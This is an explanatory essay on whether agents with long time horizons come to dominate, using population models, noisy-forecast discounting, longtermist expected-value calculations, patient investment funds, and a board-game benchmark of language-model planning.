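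Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examines the argument with a model of how groups spread. If $x_i$ is group $i$'s share of the population, $f_i$ the rate at which it spreads, and $\bar f$ the average rate of the whole population, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

A group's share of the population rises as long as the group spreads faster than average. Crawford starts with a population in which 1% are what he calls aligned longtermists, people who care strongly about the future and share Christiano's values. The other 99% care mainly about the near future.

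If the aligned group spreads at a rate of 1.5 and the others at 1, the aligned group's share reaches 60% after ten periods. If the rates are 1.1 and 1, its share takes about 17 periods to reach 5% (Crawford gives 7, which does not fit his equation) and 46 to reach half. If the aligned group's rate always exceeds the others' by at least some fixed amount, its share approaches 100%.

The outcome changes when Crawford adds fanatics, such as Nazis or religious extremists. They also care strongly about the future, but they want a very different one. In his example they start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. His equation gives these shares:

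| Period | Aligned (rate 1.5) | Fanatics (rate 1.8) | Short-term (rate 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | almost 0 |

The aligned group's share of the population grows at first because most people belong to a group that spreads more slowly. Its share shrinks once the fanatics have pushed the average rate above 1.5. Starting numbers affect only the timing. If the fanatics had started with a thousandth as many members, they would have overtaken the aligned group about 23 periods later.

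The aligned group can still win if no fanatical movement keeps its lead. In another of Crawford's examples, the aligned group starts with 5% of the population and always spreads at a rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% each. In every period, one fanatical group spreads at a rate of 2 and the other nine at 0.8. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the aligned group, but each averages only 0.92 over ten periods. By then the aligned group has about 95% of the population.

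The fanatics' victory is consistent with the claim that long-run agents win, because fanatics are long-run agents too. But the model does not establish that claim, because Crawford chose its rates for illustration and nobody has measured them. He doubts that aligned longtermists would always spread faster than people with short-term goals. Longtermists may hesitate to take drastic action because they know that its distant consequences are uncertain and that they are unsure what is valuable, while someone who cares only about her own career can build institutions that last for centuries.

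The model also assumes that everyone has equal influence and that nobody can fix a society's values permanently. If a technology made it possible to fix values in period 5 of the example with one fanatical group, people with short-term goals would still be 81% of the population.

### Will the competition end?

Farmers replaced hunter-gatherers because they could feed more people from the same land and so won territory, although early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses this as a historical example of an evolutionary future, one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He identifies three things that could prevent such a future:

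- A world government could ban practices that are advantageous in competition but unwanted.
- Separate powers could coordinate closely enough to do the same.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors.

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage. If such a future would be inevitable without any of these safeguards, its probability is at least the probability that there will be no world government, times the probability that there will then be no strong coordination, times the probability that there will then be no strong defensive advantage. This assumes that humanity does not first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI. If each of the three probabilities is one half, the minimum is 12.5%. To get the minimum below 1% with three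 equal probabilities, someone would have to be almost 80% confident of each safeguard, even if the earlier ones had failed.

The evidence for each safeguard is mixed. Human societies have grown from bands into large states, but no state has ruled the world. Even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time life on Earth has left. Artificial agents might preserve a society's values indefinitely by correcting errors in their copies. Rivals might also jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the machines. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote innocent-looking code that would make a nuclear inspection device accept objects with very little fissile material as real weapons.

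Present conditions may also make competition look weaker than it will be later. Assadi points out that many people now live far above subsistence and can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage. Technology also changes too fast for the most competitive institutions of one era to spread everywhere. If growth eventually stops, both conditions could disappear.

Christiano's argument also depends on when the competition ends. In the three-agent example, the impatient agent still owns 18% of the wealth after 20 periods, but less than 1% after 100. The later the competition ends, the less influence impatient agents would keep and the more time there would be for Hanson's prediction to come true. If defence becomes much easier than attack, groups could compete hard until they are safe and then live by their own values. Assadi notes that they might have to give up present consumption for benefits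 in the far future, so this route may also require patience.

Hanson thinks only a strong government over the whole civilisation could stop evolution from reshaping our descendants' values. He thinks the drawbacks would be too great, because a civilisation that prevented such change might slowly decay, and its control would last only until it met competitors from elsewhere.

### Would it be good if they won?

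In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson calls the arrival of dominant agents with long views "a very good thing" because short-sighted people neglect avoidable risks to the whole future. He admits that these agents might fight over what the future should be like and that their preferences might differ from those of people alive at the time. His argument supports the claim that they would take care of the future, but not that they would make it good for anyone else.

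Christiano's impression is that people reason about the distant future in a more socially praiseworthy way than about their own next year, that few would claim a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves, and that most want to reflect before making their values permanent. He therefore expects a future shaped by humanity's long-run wishes to be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. But as he acknowledges, he drew these impressions mostly from academics and intellectuals, and what people say about the distant future may not show how they would use power over it.

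Crawford's point about fanatics is the most direct challenge to this part of the argument. Fanatical ideologies have spread fast in times of fear and crisis, and fanatics are more willing than others to seize power by force. Even if people with good values gained full control, he adds, they might fail to build machines that share those values, or later regret the values they had chosen. Assadi argues more generally that being good at surviving is different from being morally desirable, and that nobody has shown the two always go together. For example, he takes from Bostrom the possibility that digital minds could lose conscious experience altogether if it did not help them compete.

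Christiano thinks altruists would create most of the future's value even with 1% of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large new populations or to make sure that new minds enjoy their lives. In Crawford's example with one fanatical group, the aligned group's share falls to 1.2% by period 20 and 0.06% by period 30.

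## What limits how far ahead it pays to look?

An agent can give the distant future full weight and still act mostly on near-term effects. Caring about the distant future can guide its choices only if it can predict the effects of its actions that far ahead and those effects last. When forecasts get worse with distance, or later events undo what the agent does today, it plans over a shorter period than the one it cares about.

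### How noisy forecasts imitate impatience

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models an agent that does not discount the future but has to estimate the value of future events. The agent knows that events of a certain kind have values with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$. When it imagines a particular event $t$ periods away, it forms an estimate $s$, which equals the event's true value $u$ plus a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The variance of the error grows with $t$.

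The agent's best guess combines the average and the estimate, weighting each by one divided by its variance:

$$\frac{\mu/\sigma_u^2+s/\sigma_t^2}{1/\sigma_u^2+1/\sigma_t^2}=\mu+D(t)\,(s-\mu),\qquad D(t)=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_t^2/\sigma_u^2}$$

Over many such guesses the errors cancel, so the average guess is $\mu+D(t)(u-\mu)$. If $\mu$ is zero, this is simply $D(t)\,u$, as though the agent had multiplied the true value by a discount weight. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting. If the error variance grows in proportion to distance, then

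$$D(t)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha t}$$

where $\alpha$ is the error variance at a distance of one period divided by $\sigma_u^2$. This is the hyperbolic curve that fitted GPT-4o's choices between sums of money.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the agent chooses between a reward worth 10 now and one worth 15 in ten periods. On average it guesses that the later reward is worth 7.5, so it usually takes the earlier one. If both rewards are thirty periods further away, its average guesses are 2.5 and 3, and it leans towards the later one. It therefore tends to reverse its choice as the rewards approach, like the farmer with the early feast. Unlike a farmer who foresees her own weakness, it would give up nothing to bind itself to its earlier choice, because it expects its later guesses to be better informed.

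The further away an event is, the closer the guesses are to the average for that kind of event, which need not be zero. If $\mu$ is 1, a harm of −1 looks neutral on average when it is ten periods away, and looks like a benefit when it is further away than that. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a distant pothole. Swerving would mean a loss of 2 and hitting the hole a loss of 4, but most potholes are small and she can barely see this one, so on average she expects a loss of 1.3 from hitting it and drives on.

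An observer who knows the true values and sees only the agent's choices would estimate $D(t)$ and mistake it for a time preference. Unlike a preference for the present, however, as-if discounting shrinks when forecasts improve. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a foraging task with similar delays. They also cite studies in which people with higher intelligence scores discount less. The monkey experiment is better evidence because the same animals behaved differently in the two tasks, while people with higher scores may also differ in other ways.

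Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* applies the same reasoning to charitable projects, using data from trials in development economics. In its preferred estimates, a forecast benefit keeps 10% of its stated value after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 years. Both figures fit the formula above with $\alpha$ at about 0.016 per year. The figures are extrapolations, since no trial has run for centuries, and they depend heavily on modelling choices.

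Even so, noise of this kind discounts the distant future far less than a constant rate would. A constant rate that left 10% after 561 years would leave about a hundred-billionth after 6,168. If an action could bring the same benefit in each of the next million years, a patient agent with perfect foresight would give the first century 0.01% of its total weight. With $\alpha$ at 0.016, the agent would give it about 10%, a thousand times as much, but would still give 90% to later years.

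### When later events cancel the effect

Few actions bring the same benefit for a million years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) asks how fast an effect can fade before a patient agent should stop aiming at it. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the far future. Tarsney grants its usual assumptions, that the agent wants to maximize expected total welfare and does not discount future welfare, and uses cautious estimates for almost everything else.

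The agent can spend a million dollars on public health programmes, which produce 10,000 years of healthy life, or on work that makes human extinction slightly less likely. Tarsney takes the 10,000 years as one unit of value and counts only what the extinction work achieves more than a thousand years from now.

Two kinds of event can end the benefit of that achievement. Suppose the money saves humanity from a plague that would have killed everyone. The benefit ends if a war destroys civilisation 50,000 years later, because the world is then as empty as the plague would have left it. It also ends at that point if another intelligent species would have evolved by then after the plague, because the world would have been inhabited again anyway. If such events come at a constant rate $r$ per year, the chance that none has happened by year $t$ is $e^{-rt}$, which again acts as a discount weight.

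In one of Tarsney's models, people stay on Earth. Let $p$ be the amount by which the money raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years, and $v$ the value of civilisation per year. The expected gain is

$$p\,v\int_0^{T}e^{-rt}\,dt\;\approx\;\frac{p\,v}{r}$$

where $T$ is the date at which Earth becomes uninhabitable, at least 500 million years away. The approximation holds if cancelling events are likely to come well before then. Six billion people living good lives give a $v$ of 600,000 units per year.

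To estimate $p$, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so $p$ is $2\times10^{-14}$. Then $pv$ is $1.2\times10^{-8}$, and the work on extinction beats the health programmes only if $r$ is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year.

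In the other model, people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star on average. The settled volume grows with the cube of time. Since

$$\int_0^\infty t^3e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{6}{r^4}$$

a tenfold fall in $r$ can raise the gain ten-thousandfold, compared with tenfold on Earth. The table shows the expected gain from the work on extinction, in units of what the health programmes achieve.

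| Cancelling events per year | People stay on Earth | People settle the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

With settlement, the dividing line is about 1.35 in 10,000 per year. Tarsney thinks the true rate is probably below 1 in 100 but finds little evidence to narrow it further. The rate depends partly on how often civilisations arise elsewhere, and published estimates of that differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 99% of the gain comes within the first million years. A patient agent who accepts that rate should look ahead thousands or millions of years, but has little reason to plan for billions.

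An agent that is unsure of the rate shouldn't just use a middling value, because low rates add so much to the expected gain. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is one in a million. This scenario alone adds $47\text{ million}\times10^{-6}=47$ units to the expected gain, far more than the health programmes do. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if one is willing to maximise expected value whatever the probabilities.

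However, this result depends on tiny chances. The scenario has a probability of one in a million, and within it the money makes the difference with a probability of $2\times10^{-14}$. The agent therefore gives up 10,000 years of healthy life for a chance of 2 in $10^{20}$. If it ignored everything less likely than one in a trillion, it would choose the health programmes. Tarsney calls reliance on such chances Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, and leaves open whether it is a mistake. He adds that someone with more optimistic estimates of $p$ and the other quantities may not need to rely on chances smaller than about one in 100 million.

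### The reply from lasting states

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the worry that the expected difference between two actions may shrink so fast with time that near-term effects dominate. They accept the hypothesis for some choices but not for how a society spends its money. Their argument relies on persistent states, which are conditions of the world that tend to last extremely long once they begin. If the world could soon enter either of two such states, one much better than the other, an action that changes their odds has effects that don't wash out.

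Extinction is their clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again, whereas if it survives it may last a very long time. Another is a world controlled by an artificial superintelligence. Such a system could copy itself and keep its goals for as long as civilisation exists, so the goals it started with would matter for that whole period.

The table compares bed nets against malaria, which save about 0.025 lives per \$100, with three ways of reducing such risks. For each of the three, it gives the expected number of future lives saved per \$100, counting equally valuable effects as lives saved, under three estimates of how many people are still to come.

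| Spending | $10^{24}$ people | $10^{18}$ people | $10^{14}$ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The lowest estimate assumes ten billion people per century for a million years, all on Earth. On that estimate, only the work on AI does more good per dollar than the bed nets, and its figures are the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the risk of catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that a billion dollars would remove 1% of that risk. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence for these figures, and that the result would reverse if the risk were 0.001% and a billion dollars removed only 0.001% of it. They consider such low figures unreasonable but grant that others may disagree.

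The disagreement with Tarsney's cautious calculation is mostly about how much risk money can reduce today. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, a million dollars lowers the risk by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's $p$. If humanity then survives the next thousand years, increasing $p$ by that factor in Tarsney's Earth-bound model raises the dividing line for $r$ to about 0.6% per year. Effects on the far future could then determine the choice even for a civilisation expected to last only a few thousand years.

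The larger figure also makes the gamble less extreme. Spending a billion dollars has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, and people already wear helmets to guard against one-in-a-million risks. But a donor who gives \$10,000 of that billion has only a one in ten billion chance of averting it. Greaves and MacAskill think that if their argument fails, its dependence on small chances is one of the most likely reasons.

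It is doubtful that any good decision rule keeps an agent from favoring minute chances of enormous prizes. An agent might face a series of gambles, each offering a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize than the one before. If it prefers each gamble to the previous one, it ends up accepting a minute chance of an enormous prize. To avoid this, it must at some step refuse a tiny drop in probability however much larger the prize becomes, which also seems unreasonable.

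Greaves and MacAskill also discuss people who do not know what to look for. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. They reply that an agent can only act on its present evidence, and that work on a known danger is more likely to help than to harm. This reply supports choosing the option that looks best now, but an agent still has a reason to wait until it knows more.

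### Spending now or investing for later

An agent that cannot yet find a good way to help the future can invest its money and let a later generation choose how to spend it. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could set up a fund to do this, citing the economist Philip Trammell, who has written about patient philanthropy. Investing is often worthwhile for a patient agent because most savers discount the future more heavily than it does, which keeps the interest rate above the agent's break-even rate.

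The fund may not last, though. Thieves, wars or governments can take the money, and later trustees can spend it on something else as their values drift. If the fund earns a return $g$ and has a chance $f$ of failing each year, the expected value of 1 unit after $n$ years is

$$\big[(1+g)(1-f)\big]^n$$

At a return of 5%, the results after 100 years are:

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance that the fund survives | Value if it survives | Expected value |
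|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 131 | 131 |
| 2% | 13% | 131 | 17 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 131 | 0.8 |

Investing beats spending on average if the annual chance of failure is below about 4.8%. But even at 2%, the fund will probably end up worth nothing, so an agent whose cause has sharply diminishing returns may prefer 1 unit for certain. The agent could also split the money between funds that are unlikely to fail together.

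Uncertainty about the failure rate makes investing more attractive, just as uncertainty about $r$ strengthened the case for the distant future in Tarsney's models. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 4%. The average is still 2%, but the expected value after a century is 67 instead of 17, because nearly all of it comes from the case in which the fund is safe.

Greaves and MacAskill think an annual failure rate of 2% is a cautious estimate. It implies about a 90% chance of failure within a century, and would have given Texas's Permanent School Fund, founded in 1854, only a one in thirty chance of surviving until now. Real returns on shares and housing averaged about 7% a year from 1870 to 2015, although Greaves and MacAskill expect lower returns in future. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be paid out in two stages, and by 1990 the funds had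 grown to almost \$5 million and \$2.3 million. The Texas and Franklin funds are all examples that survived. Greaves and MacAskill don't know of many similar funds that failed, but nobody seems to have counted them.

Whether to wait also depends on what the money can buy later. If the best opportunities get 3% worse each year, investing at a 5% return with a 2% chance of failure is no longer better than spending now, since $1.05\times0.98\times0.97$ is just below 1. If they don't get worse, waiting another year may always be better than spending, so the agent needs some rule for when to stop waiting. Greaves and MacAskill's fund would pay out whenever it found an action good enough for the far future.

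Waiting has a further advantage if forecasts improve. Suppose a donor can support either of two projects, but only one of them works, and it does 10 units of good per unit of money. If she can't tell them apart, spending now does 5 units of good on average. If research will identify the right one within ten years, and her fund has a 5% annual return and a 2% chance of failing each year, waiting does 13.3 units on average. But if there is also a 10% chance each year that the problem becomes impossible to solve, waiting does only 4.6 units, and she should spend now. Work to prevent extinction can be urgent for the same reason, because money that arrives in 500 years can't prevent a catastrophe that happens in 100.

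### Wanting a distant result without planning for it

Planning skill sets another limit. Suppose a game lasts six turns and only the money a player has at the end counts. A machine costs 10 and yields 3 in every turn after the player buys it. If he buys it in the first turn, it returns 15 by the end. A player who looks only three turns ahead sees a return of 9 and refuses, even though he cares only about his final total. He makes the same choice as a player who can see the whole game but has a discount factor below about 0.87.

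*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) puts language models into a richer game of this kind, based on the board game *Sidereal Confluence*. Each player controls an economy that lacks some of the resources it needs. Every turn, the players negotiate trades in ordinary language, convert some resources into others, and make sealed bids for colonies and technologies that will produce more in later turns. A player's score is the undiscounted value of their holdings after the last turn, so a good player invests early, lets production build up, and turns it into points near the end.

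Feng and colleagues ran games in which one model controlled every player, as well as a 20-game tournament between different models. In the single-model games, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best, and GPT-4o-mini did far worse. Nearly all models could follow the rules and make valid moves, but even the stronger ones planned poorly over several turns. In a typical failure, an agent saved its resources and kept its stocks balanced, which looked sensible in each turn, but it bought too few productive assets early on and had little to convert into points at the end.

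The same agents also made mistakes unrelated to time. GPT-4o-mini traded three units of industrial goods, listed at a total value of 3, for one ship listed at 1, and treated the trade as a good deal. Others accepted the first reasonable offer for a scarce item even when a second buyer was waiting. Such mistakes make poor calculation a more likely cause of the low investment than a preference for early rewards, especially since language models' questionnaire answers have shown lower discount rates than people's.

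The evidence for underinvestment is limited. Feng and colleagues found it by reading game records and did not measure how often it occurred or how much it lowered scores. They did not train the models for the game, and they used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so newer or specially trained models may plan better. A direct test would be to have the same model play with and without a tool that calculates each asset's future yield. If the tool made the model invest early, the model had lacked foresight. If the model still invested too little, it might not be treating the final score as its goal.
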